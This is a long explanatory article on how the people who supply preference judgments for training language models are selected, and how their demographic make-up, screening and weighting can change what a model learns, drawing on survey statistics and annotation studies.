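# Representative Sampling, Selection by Lot and Reweighting of the People Whose Values Shape AI

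## What does it mean to draw an AI system's values from a representative group?

Human judgments partly shape the behaviour of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers pay people to compare a model's answers, collect reactions from users, and sometimes ask members of the public what rules a model should follow. Only a small number of people can contribute, while the finished system may serve a whole country or many countries. Representative selection is the attempt to choose a group of contributors that can stand for that larger population. Its methods come from survey statistics and from sortition, the practice of filling a decision-making or advisory body by lottery.

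### How human judgments enter a model

Training begins with a model that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method of that name (RLHF) in three steps. Developers first train the model to answer users' questions. They then collect preference data, which record which of several responses people judged better, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score responses by how much people would prefer them. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Another part rewards answers that a computer can check, which works for mathematics but not for moral disputes.

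Judgments also enter through written principles. A developer can draw up an AI constitution, a set of principles for training or guiding a model, and have an AI system judge responses against it. The people who write or approve the constitution then make many of the judgments that would otherwise come from annotators, the people developers pay to rate, rank or label outputs. Judgments enter a third way through evaluation, when people compare finished models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that training and this kind of evaluation have the same paired-comparison structure. An unrepresentative group of judges could therefore shape a model and later rate it highly.

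Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether abortion is wrong. Response A sets out the main moral positions without choosing between them, and response B gives a direct opinion. Annotators see both and pick one. Liu and colleagues give an easier example from a dataset called PRISM. When asked who is president of South Africa, one model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer. Facts largely settle that comparison, but the choice between the abortion responses depends on what the annotator values and what they think a chatbot is for.

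The standard statistical model of such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each response a hidden score $r$ and assumes that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If 60 percent of annotators pick A, the best-fitting difference in scores, $r_A-r_B$, is $\ln(0.60/0.40)$, or about 0.41. If 45 percent pick A, the difference is about −0.20, so B scores higher. The last training step then maximises the expected score minus a penalty for departing from the model's earlier behaviour. The developer sets the penalty's strength, $\tau$. In a simplified case with only these two responses, equally likely at the start, the optimal chatbot gives A with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)/\tau})$. At $\tau = 1$ it reproduces the annotators' split. At $\tau = 0.1$ it gives A 98 percent of the time if 60 percent of annotators picked A, and 12 percent of the time if 45 percent did.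 Real reward models score a huge range of prompts with shared parameters, so no single question follows this arithmetic exactly, but a modest difference in who the annotators are can still produce a large difference in what users see.

A comparison records very little of the annotator's thinking. Someone who picks A because they think chatbots should stay out of politics leaves the same record as someone who found A better written. Comparisons also omit the strength of a preference and do not let people separate their own taste from their view of the public good, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026). Developers then average the comparisons into one reward model. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) describes an attempt to record more, in which five computer science graduate students each took a disputed request from CoVal, OpenAI's dataset of public input on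 model behaviour, and wrote down the ideal answer and the considerations that ought to govern it. Some annotators may have no view to record. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people readily answer questions on which they hold no real opinion. Better recruitment would not solve this problem, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that developers should deal with it before they worry about how to combine preferences.

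The instructions annotators receive also matter. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents the Community Alignment dataset, whose 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India were told to rely only on their own opinions. Other projects give annotators a rubric. Annotators who follow a rubric faithfully apply the developer's standard, so it matters less whether they resemble the public.

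### From a population to a panel

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) likens building a preference dataset to conducting a survey, and the same terms apply to both. The target population is everyone the contributors should represent; for the abortion question, it might be all adults in the United States. The sampling frame is the list or channel recruiters can use to reach those people, such as an address register or an online survey company's membership. People who agree to take part form the pool, from which the organisers choose the panel, the final group that answers the questions or deliberates.

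People are left out at every stage. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (Baltes and Ralph, 2020) gives the example of a researcher who wants to study a city's households and picks 100 numbers at random from its phone book. A household without a listed number cannot be selected, even if the draw is fair.

In a simple random sample, every member of the sampling frame has the same chance of selection. According to Baltes and Ralph, stopping "random" pedestrians on a street corner does not meet this standard, and neither does advertising on social networks. Sortition also uses a lottery, but to fill a body that will advise or decide. A quota sets a minimum and a maximum number of panel members with some characteristic, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, but does not specify how the organisers find them. A weight is the number by which analysts multiply a person's answer when they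 add up the results. Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, cites an American mental health survey whose core sample was 47.5 percent male when the population was 49.1 percent male. To correct for sex alone, analysts would multiply each man's answer by 49.1/47.5, or about 1.03, and each woman's by about 0.97.

### Sampling error and bias

Even a perfect lottery yields a panel that differs somewhat from the population, since another draw would have picked other people. Statisticians call this sampling error. For a share $p$ in a simple random sample of $n$ people, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

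$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The margin of error is widest when opinion splits evenly, at about 3 percentage points for 1,000 respondents and about 15 for 40. Halving it takes four times as many people, and the size of the population hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. If 60 percent of a random panel of 40 prefer response A, the share in the population could plausibly be from 45 to 75 percent. If it were 45 percent, the chatbot in the example above would have learned to give the other answer.

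The sample size $n$ here is the number of people. Forty annotators who each judge a thousand pairs produce 40,000 comparisons, but those comparisons still reflect only forty people's views on abortion.

Bias is error that goes in the same direction however many people take part. The standard example is the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine that polled more than 10 million people before the 1936 presidential election and received 2.4 million replies. According to Zhao, the magazine put Franklin Roosevelt at 43 percent, and he won with 62. The margin of error for a random sample of that size is about 0.06 points, but the actual error was 19 points, about 300 times larger. Textbooks attribute the error to the magazine's lists, which leaned towards the wealthy. Zhao also reports a later explanation, that the error came from the millions who never replied. On either explanation, posting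 another 10 million ballots in the same way would have narrowed the margin of error without correcting the bias.

The same caution applies to annotators. A random sample of 3,603 people would have a margin of error of 1.6 points, but the Community Alignment annotators came through a data-labelling company, and the formula doesn't measure how such workers differ from other adults in their countries. In their encyclopedia entry *Errors*, Mosteller and Elashoff record a complaint that statisticians have studied sampling error so hard that they have neglected other kinds of error, which are often more important.

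### What "representative" has meant

Writers use "representative" to mean different things. In four papers of 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller collected the ways writers used "representative sample". *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) lists six of them: mere praise for the data, the absence of selective forces, a miniature of the population, a typical or ideal case, coverage of the population's variety, and a placeholder for a sampling method that the writer specifies later. *Approaches to Representativeness in Previous Corpus Linguistic Research* (Egbert, Biber and Gray, 2022) reports ten uses among linguists who assemble collections of texts, including "good enough for a particular purpose" and the view that no collection is ever representative.

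Nineteenth-century investigators followed the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet's notion of the "average man", studying typical people and avoiding extreme ones (Bethlehem, 2009, *The rise of survey sampling*). The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to decide who is typical. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) discusses *Middletown*, Helen and Robert Lynd's bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, which readers took as a portrait of the nation. The Lynds wanted a city as representative as possible of American life, but they chose one with few black and foreign-born residents, which they admitted was unusual for an industrial city, and they left Muncie's black residents out of their results.

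Anders Kiaer, the director of Norway's statistical bureau, proposed in 1895 that a sample should be a miniature of the population. His survey covered 13 of the country's 61 cities and 109 of its 498 municipalities, in proportions that gave each main industry its correct weight, and enumerators were told to visit rich, middle-class and poor houses. The sample now had to reproduce the variation among people, which the study of typical cases had discarded. But a miniature can match the population only on characteristics that someone has chosen and counted, and a small one can't cover many combinations of them. Two sexes, five age bands, four regions and four levels of education make 160 combinations, four times the number of seats on a panel of 40.

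Arthur Bowley, a professor in London, emphasised equal chance of selection. On this view, a sample is representative because of how it is drawn, whatever the group looks like afterwards. A random draw lets statisticians calculate a margin of error for any question, including ones no census covers, such as opinions on abortion. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman used Italian census data to show that hand-balanced samples could give poor estimates. He also broadened Bowley's idea. In the theory that grew from his work, people may have different chances of selection, provided the statistician knows those chances and can correct for them with weights. Chasalow and Levy observe that Neyman spoke of a representative *method*, which avoided vouching for any particular sample. They also quote a statistician's remark from 1939 that long-run fairness gives "but little aid and comfort to the victim of a poor draw".

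A sample has coverage if it includes every relevant group, in any proportion. This is looser than a miniature, which must match the population's proportions, but stricter in that no relevant group can be missing. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compare coverage to Noah's Ark and note a 1971 proposal to choose committees this way to avoid the biases of whoever appoints them.

The political sense of "representative" is older than all the statistical ones. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the philosopher Hanna Pitkin used "descriptive representation" to mean standing for people by resembling them, as distinct from acting as their elected or accountable agent. The political and statistical senses are easy to mix. George Gallup, who built his polling business in the 1930s, advertised his samples as miniature electorates that would restore the voice of the common man. According to a historian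 whom Chasalow and Levy cite, his early polls undersampled women, immigrants, African Americans and people with low incomes, partly because these groups did not fit the pollsters' idea of a likely voter. Political theorists also disagree about whether resembling the public, even accurately, entitles anyone to speak for it.

Chasalow and Levy conclude that "representative" can "rarely stand alone", as the example of a small panel illustrates. Suppose organisers want 40 people to advise on how a chatbot should discuss abortion. They draw them by lottery from a complete register of adults, and everyone selected agrees to serve, so the panel fully meets the equal-chance standard. If 2 percent of adults belong to a religious minority with its own teaching on abortion, the probability that the panel includes nobody from that minority is $0.98^{40}$, or 45 percent, in which case it fails on coverage.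 There is also about a one in twelve chance that at least 26 of the 40 will be of the same sex, which would make the panel a poor miniature of the population.

The organisers could reserve two seats for the minority. This guarantees that the group is included, but it now holds 5 percent of the panel, two and a half times its share of the population, and individuals no longer have equal chances of selection. If the panel members only rate responses, this does little harm, because analysts can give each of the two a weight of 0.4 to restore the population's proportions. If the panel drafts principles together, there are no separate answers to weight, and including two people who know the tradition from the inside may improve the text more than the correct ratio would.

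## Who has supplied the human judgments used to train AI systems?

The best-documented annotators are the roughly 40 people OpenAI hired to train InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI recruited them through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of a voluntary, anonymous survey of the team, which 19 people answered. By nationality, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points in these figures, and the half of the team that did not answer may have been different.

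OpenAI surveyed 21 annotators from an earlier project on summarising text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported that they were more likely to be white and American, and argued that annotators should include members of the groups a model will affect. Two years later, more than half of the InstructGPT respondents described themselves as Southeast Asian.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited workers in the United States, mainly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) distinguishes a core group, who regularly received high-priority tasks, from a larger group, who mostly tried to provoke harmful responses from the model and picked the worse of each pair. The table compares both groups with OpenAI's team.

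| Share of survey respondents | InstructGPT (19 people) | Anthropic, core group (28) | Anthropic, larger group (115) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 44% | 46% | 52% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 25% |
| 55 or over | 5% | 0% | 16% |
| White | 32% | 68% | 82% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 16% | 4% | 1% |
| University degree | 89% | 71% | 64% |

The groups differ in age and ethnicity, but all three are highly educated. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) compares the public with 324 American workers whom Anthropic paid to attack its models. The workers were 79 percent white, close to the census figure of 75.8 percent, but 66 percent had a degree, twice the national share of 32.9 percent. Google's *LaMDA* (2022) has similar tables for the raters of an early chatbot. It reports that too many were aged 25 to 34 and that the raters may not reflect the chatbot's users.

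Headcounts also don't show how unequally people contributed. When Anthropic was choosing its core group, roughly 20 workers had supplied about 80 percent of its data. Similarly, about 50 of the 324 attackers produced about 80 percent of the attacks, so on average each of them produced about 20 times as many as each of the others.

Some of the judgments came from websites rather than hired annotators. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of developers' public documents, reports that Anthropic first trained its reward models on preferences drawn from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. Meta later used Anthropic's published comparisons, among other datasets, to begin training the reward models for Llama 2, so the choices of a few dozen American crowdworkers helped shape a second company's model.

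### How hiring and screening shape the group

Anthropic tried using workers in other countries and a less selective pool on Mechanical Turk. Its researchers judged from spot checks that the data were considerably worse, so they kept to Americans with the site's "Masters" qualification. They may have been right about the quality, but they excluded every other country from the sampling frame without a systematic study.

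The way people are paid affects how much each person contributes. Anthropic's core group came in roughly equal numbers from Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task, and Upwork, where the company could pay by the hour. In a typical week, the Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80 to 85 percent of the group's comparisons. They took on more work, and payment by the task encouraged them to finish each conversation quickly.

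Some developers also screened workers for language skills. For Llama 2, Meta tested candidates' grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, and checked that their answers on sensitive topics matched its guidelines. Chalkidis cautions that these tests may have applied only to the people who wrote example answers, not to those who compared responses. Anthropic spot-checked its most prolific workers' writing, conjecturing that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge responses better. Such screening probably favours graduates and fluent English speakers, but outsiders can't tell how much of the skew it caused without figures on who failed.

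OpenAI screened applicants for agreement with its own researchers. Applicants flagged sensitive text, including political and judgmental material, and ranked responses. The pass mark on each exercise was about 75 percent agreement with the researchers' answers, but it was not strict. The researchers also graded applicants' responses to delicate prompts. The company could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging and tried to assemble a team that covered many of them.

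Such a screen filters out more dissent when more of the test consists of politically disputed comparisons. Suppose an applicant agrees with the researchers on 90 percent of routine comparisons but only 30 percent of disputed ones. If a tenth of the test is disputed, the applicant scores 84 percent and passes. If a third is disputed, the score falls to 70 percent. Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's screen did not produce an unusually uniform team. Ouyang and colleagues also hired annotators from the same vendors without screening them, and these annotators agreed with one another 77 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the screened team.

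The company's values are more visible in its written instructions. OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, but reversed that order for the final evaluations. A contractor could therefore prefer a response during training and reject it during evaluation without any change of opinion. The researchers also revised the instructions during the project and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

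Companies may remove annotators or their answers after the work has begun, often because of low agreement. Anthropic found low agreement a poor guide, because workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Dropping them would have removed the people working on the hardest questions. Removing inconsistent annotators can also change the results. When *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* filtered out highly inconsistent annotators in two datasets, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. Removing random noise should have changed far fewer verdicts, and the analysis found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions.

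To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor rank each set of four to nine responses, so in most of its data other annotators could not outvote an unusual judgment. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, all from the same person.

### Specialists, users and AI feedback

As models have improved, fewer people can tell whether their answers are right. Data companies such as Surge AI and Mercor now recruit doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade answers in their own fields. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that if annotators supply evidence about facts, developers should choose them for their expertise and may exclude people who lack it. That reasoning supports having doctors grade answers about drug doses. But when the question is how a chatbot should discuss abortion, a doctor can correct the medical claims but has no special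 standing on the moral ones. A workforce of professionals also differs more from the public in education than the crowdworkers did.

Users of AI systems also supply judgments. By January 2024, ChatGPT users in 193 countries could give feedback on its responses, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (González Barman et al., 2024). That figure doesn't show which countries the feedback came from, and the users who give feedback are self-selected. Users also influence training by supplying prompts. Most of the prompts for InstructGPT came from OpenAI's customers. For most of the project, the company admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

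AI models now do much of the comparing that people used to do. A developer asks a language model which of two responses is better and trains on its answers. Coyne reports that this costs much less than human feedback and that in early studies it did about as well or better on benchmarks. Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, relies on an AI constitution, which the company presented as a way to state values explicitly instead of leaving annotators to determine them implicitly. Meta reported that most of the data in Llama 3's later training came from models.

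The judging model applies the choices of whoever wrote the principles to a huge number of comparisons. Under a principle of setting out several moral positions, the model would favour response A in the abortion example every time, without any annotator seeing the pair. When a principle is vague, the model has to work out what a word like "harmful" covers, and Coyne points out that it draws on the vast body of human writing in its training data. The people who wrote that material were not sampled to represent any population.

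### What developers disclose now

Developers used to publish more about annotators than they do now. Chalkidis examined the documents for six families of models, up to mid-2025. OpenAI (for GPT-4 and its successors), Google (for Gemma) and Alibaba (for Qwen) disclosed nothing about how they hired, selected or prepared annotators. For Gemini, Google said it considered gender, age and ethnic diversity in "certain" data projects, but did not make clear whether these included preference data. Meta described its tests for Llama 2 annotators but not their number or demographics, and its documents for later Llama models do not describe hiring.

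Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include a section on crowd workers. ConductAtlas, a website that catalogues companies' policies, quotes from this section of the 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8. According to the quoted passage, the workers choose between responses, evaluate safety and attack the model. Anthropic says it will work only with platforms that believe in fair pay and maintain safe workplaces. The passage does not give the workers' number, countries or demographics. In the card for Claude Opus 5, the section on crowd workers begins on the same page as those on training data and usage policy.

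A broader measure also shows little openness. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators, which in its first edition, in October 2023, included whether they disclosed the wages they paid for data work. The average score in that edition was 37, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. In 2025 it was 40, down significantly from the year before, according to Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). The index covers much besides annotators, so a company could score higher without describing them. For most of the models in Chalkidis's survey, outsiders could not fill in any row of the table above.

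### Do annotators' own values enter at all?

A company could answer that its annotators need not be representative, because they apply its guidelines and not their own opinions. In this arrangement, which Coyne calls "extension", annotators extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, and the designers can overrule them. Ouyang and colleagues largely accept that description, writing that they aligned InstructGPT to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study" as well as to those of the annotators. If extension is the aim, an unrepresentative team is not a defect, because a developer would want annotators who think as its researchers do.

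Some of the InstructGPT results support this answer. The researchers divided their annotators into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each group. The models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by annotators in their training groups and 69.6 percent of those made by the remaining group. The unscreened annotators also preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the people who had trained it. So it made little difference, on average, which of these people supplied the data. But they all came through the same two vendors, and the average covers mostly tasks such as writing stories and brainstorming, so a large disagreement over a few moral questions would barely change it.

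The evidence on the other side begins with how often annotators disagreed under the same guidelines. Suppose every comparison had one correct answer under the guidelines and each annotator found it independently with probability $q$. Two annotators would then agree with probability

$$q^2+(1-q)^2.$$

For agreement of 73 percent, $q$ is about 0.84, so each annotator would depart from the guidelines on roughly one comparison in six. Some of these departures occur because people get tired or the two responses are nearly equal in quality, not because of the annotators' values. In OpenAI's summarisation project, a task with much less moral content, the researchers agreed with one another only 73 percent of the time.

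The wording of the instructions is better evidence that annotators had room for their own views. OpenAI's guidelines for the final evaluations define helpful, truthful and harmless at some length, but tell annotators to use their "best judgment" on difficult trade-offs and to ask in borderline cases which response they would rather receive. Coyne argues that an annotator with such instructions can't tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or a personal sense of harm, and that the resulting data probably mix all three. Anthropic went further and largely let its workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, although it gave them examples and discussed difficult cases with them. Its researchers agreed with the workers about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

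Guidelines therefore keep annotators' values out only when they are specific enough to decide the case. A rule against giving opinions on abortion settles the choice between responses A and B, whoever applies it, whereas an instruction to prefer the more helpful and less harmful response leaves the choice to the annotator. Even when annotators have that choice, the make-up of the team changes the result only if people from different backgrounds tend to choose differently. Testing that requires a record of who made each judgment.

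## How much does the make-up of the contributors change what a model learns?

Suppose two groups of people compare responses X and Y to the same question, and X is preferred by 70 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B. A panel with equal numbers from each group favours X by 55 percent to 45. If group A makes up only a fifth of the panel and preferences within each group stay the same, support for X falls to 46 percent (0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 40), so the panel favours Y.

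A reward model trained on these comparisons reproduces the reversal, because the pooled record does not show which group each judgment came from. Training fits the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, as Liu and colleagues explain. In the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting gap between X's score and Y's therefore depends only on the pooled share that favours X. The gap is +0.20 for the balanced panel and −0.16 for the skewed one. With the weak penalty used earlier ($\tau=0.1$), the finished chatbot would give X 88 percent of the time with the balanced panel and 17 percent with the skewed one.

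More generally, if $a$ is group A's share of the panel, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of each group that prefer X, the pooled share is

$$p=p_B+a\,(p_A-p_B).$$

Changing the panel's make-up therefore shifts the result by the change in $a$, group A's share of the panel, multiplied by the gap between the groups. In this example, a 30-point change in $a$ and a 30-point gap shift the result by 9 points, and the verdict reverses when group A falls below a third of the panel.

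Skews among contributors vary in size. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that men made up 69 percent of the Indian annotators in the Community Alignment dataset and 54 percent of a subset balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. If Indian men and women differed by 10 points on a question, using the subset would move the result by 1.5 points. The skew in education is much larger. Nearly nine in ten of the InstructGPT annotators who answered OpenAI's survey had a degree, compared with about a third of American adults, so a 10-point gap between graduates and non-graduates would move the result by 5 or 6 points. Either shift could reverse a close result but not a lopsided one.

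### Differences between groups of annotators

To measure how much groups differ, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked 123 Americans to judge the safety of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Everyone judged every conversation, so differences between groups could not be due to their having seen different material. The researchers aimed for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, which covers the groups well but does not match the makeup of the US population. They excluded 19 people for careless work, leaving 104.

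Some groups agreed among themselves more than others, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latino participants agreed with one another most by a standard index of reliability, and White participants did by two other measures. The difference between the crowd and the in-house safety experts was clearer. The crowd's majority verdict contradicted the expert label in 34 percent of conversations. In 30 percent of all conversations, the expert had chosen "unsafe" and the crowd "safe". Choosing between experts and a diverse crowd would therefore have a large effect on what a developer counts as safe, even before the developer considered the crowd's demographics.

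For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) recruited participants to match the American population on sex, age and race. In one part of the resulting dataset, which is called POPQUORN, 262 people each rated 50 Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). With other traits held equal, Black participants rated the same comments 0.29 points higher than White participants did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them about half a point higher than people aged 25 to 29. Ratings did not differ detectably between men and women, or between people with and without degrees. On this evidence, a team made up almost entirely of graduates would not have biased the offensiveness ratings, but a team without older people would probably have rated the comments as less offensive.

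These estimates are less certain than they look. The regression accounts for differences between comments but not for how harshly each person rates in general, so it treats 50 ratings from one harsh judge as 50 independent ratings. Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with an earlier set of scores for the same comments. The White participants' averages correlated better with those scores (0.66) than the Black or Asian participants' did (about 0.4), and Pei and Jurgens took this as a sign that the earlier annotators were mostly White. But a sample that matches the American population contains many more White people, so their averages are based on more ratings per comment and would correlate better even if all the groups judged alike.

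### Effects on the choice and training of models

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues tested whether the choice of participants changes which model ranks highest. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held about 8,000 conversations with 21 models, many of them on controversial subjects, and scored the answers. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Google's PaLM 2 four places lower in the United States. Some of these differences are due to chance, since the order of the top ten models also changed across random samples of 100 participants. Subject matter may also explain some of them, because participants chose their own topics, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

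The researchers then simulated selection committees. They repeatedly drew 100 people from a census-matched American sample, took the model those people rated highest, and measured how well it suited everyone else. All-male committees tended to choose models that suited the sample less well than those chosen by mixed committees. All-White committees seemed to do better than mixed ones for the sample as a whole, but worse for its non-White members. An average over the whole population can therefore hide a loss to a minority. Committees of 10 or 20 were more likely than committees of 100 to pick a poor model.

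Participants who saw the most popular model's answer beside three others chose it 45 percent of the time. That is well above the 25 percent expected by chance, but they still chose another answer more often than not. Changing the committee can change which model wins without producing one that suits a majority.

The PRISM models are now several generations old, and the experiment selected among finished models instead of training new ones. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They collected ratings of chatbot responses on gender-related subjects from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then trained separate versions of seven small models on equal amounts of feedback from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants. Training on liberals'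 ratings instead of conservatives' raised a model's score for emotional awareness by 5.0 percentage points, and training on White instead of Black participants' ratings raised it by 4.7. Training on women's ratings instead of men's improved the score for toxicity by 3.4 points.

Those effects come from replacing one group entirely with another. If they mix in proportion, as in the formula above, changing a group's share by 30 percentage points would change the scores by only 1 to 1.5 points. Engineering decisions also had large effects in the same experiments, where models trained on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 53 percent more than models trained on the majority's verdict. Majority voting also magnifies the effect of a skewed panel. In the opening example, it would record X if 55 percent of the panel preferred X and Y if only 46 percent did, so the reward model would be trained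 as if the panel were unanimous in each case.

Other researchers have started with a finished model and asked whose opinions it resembles. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a dataset, OpinionQA, from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew Research polls. They compared the probabilities that nine models gave to the possible answers with the answers given by 60 groups of Americans. Their similarity score has a maximum of 1, for a perfect match, and treats neighbouring answers, such as "a great deal" and "a fair amount", as closer than opposite ones.

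OpenAI's davinci, which had no training on human feedback, matched very conservative and very liberal Americans about equally well (0.772 and 0.768). Its feedback-trained successor, text-davinci-003, matched both groups less well, especially the conservatives (0.661, against 0.711 for the liberals). The best-matched income group also changed from low to high. The overall match declined because the newer model typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one answer, so it could not closely match any group whose members disagreed.

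Santurkar and colleagues noted that the groups that gained resemble the young graduates OpenAI had hired. They did not conclude that the annotators had caused the shift, because OpenAI kept the data behind its commercial models secret. Two other results in the study also count against a simple explanation. A feedback-trained model from another company, AI21 Labs, showed no such shift. Americans over 65, who were almost absent from OpenAI's team, were a poor match for every model, including those that had never received human feedback.

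All nine models are now obsolete. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) examines a similar question in content moderation, with annotators from several parts of the world. In most comparisons, the models' judgments were closest to those of annotators in the categories "female", "30–50" and "Oceania", and furthest from those in "male", "18–30" and "sub-Saharan Africa". But in one comparison, the closest groups varied from model to model. Such comparisons show which people a model serves badly, but they can't separate the influence of annotators from that of company instructions or the text the model first learned from.

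### Predicting individuals and predicting averages

In several experiments, knowing people's backgrounds has hardly helped to predict their judgments, although it should help if backgrounds shape those judgments. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, trained a model to predict which social media comments each of 5,002 Americans would call toxic. They added a component for each person's gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people among the groups at random. The model predicted no better with the real groups than with the shuffled ones. For women, the prediction score was 62.23 out of 100 without groups, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random ones.

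This was a hard test for demographics, because the model had already seen other ratings by every person and could learn their habits directly. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) removed that advantage by testing a larger language model on people who were absent from its training data, using five datasets that included DICES and parts of POPQUORN. Adding age, gender, race and education gave almost no improvement over the text alone. These details did help when the model had already seen a person's ratings, but mainly for people whose combination of traits was unique in the data, so the model was apparently using the traits to identify individuals. But Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge an experiment by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographics improved predictions and individual identities did not.

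DICES and POPQUORN thus show differences between groups in one kind of analysis and almost no predictive value for group membership in another, and both findings can be true. Inferring one person's view from their group's average, known as the ecological fallacy, is unreliable even when the averages are far apart. In the balanced panel from the opening example, 70 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B prefer X. Always guessing X would correctly predict 55 percent of the members' choices, and knowing each member's group would raise that to 65 percent. Group membership accounts for only 9 percent of the variation in choices, but changing the mix of groups can still reverse the panel's verdict.

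*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much demographic traits explain variation in people's judgments of the same text, using DICES, POPQUORN and the cross-cultural dataset D3CODE. No single trait explained more than 6.2 percent of the variation, and in DICES the maximum was 1.7 percent. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

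These numbers look negligible partly because they depend on the square of the gap. With two groups of equal size, pairs from the same group agree more often than mixed pairs by

$$(p_A-p_B)^2.$$

The 30-point gap in the opening example would add only 9 points of agreement. An extra 3.1 points of agreement corresponds to a gap of about 18 points in how often two groups call a text offensive. Real data have more than two groups, and the gap changes from text to text, so 18 points is only a rough estimate for the most divisive trait. If it is about right, changing a group's share of the panel by 30 points would move the result by about 5 points.

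Such gaps are hard to see in individuals but matter to a reward model because of averaging. Wang and colleagues divide each judgment into a shared baseline, a shift associated with the person's group, and a personal remainder. Averaging over $n$ people divides the variance of the remainder by $n$ but leaves the group's shift in place. The researchers gave language models the annotators' demographics and prompted them to reason about how these might affect each judgment. Accuracy on individual judgments stayed at about 59 percent, but the average squared error in estimating the whole group's verdict fell by a third, from 0.191 to 0.128. Part of that improvement may come simply from varying the predictions, since a model given no information about the annotators will tend to predict the same yes or no for all of them, which is a poor estimate of a divided group.

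The main lesson for panel organisers from research on individual prediction is that a few members may not represent their group. If five members of group A join, there is about a one in six chance that most of them will prefer Y, the opposite of their group's view. Organisers need enough people from a group to reflect its average view, and they need to know which traits divide opinion before deciding which ones to match.

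### Judgments that are not settled preferences

Everything so far treats a recorded judgment as one the person would stand by. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people in PRISM who had rated an identical exchange more than once. One person scored the same friendly chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests, one person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls 100 and a reworded version 0.

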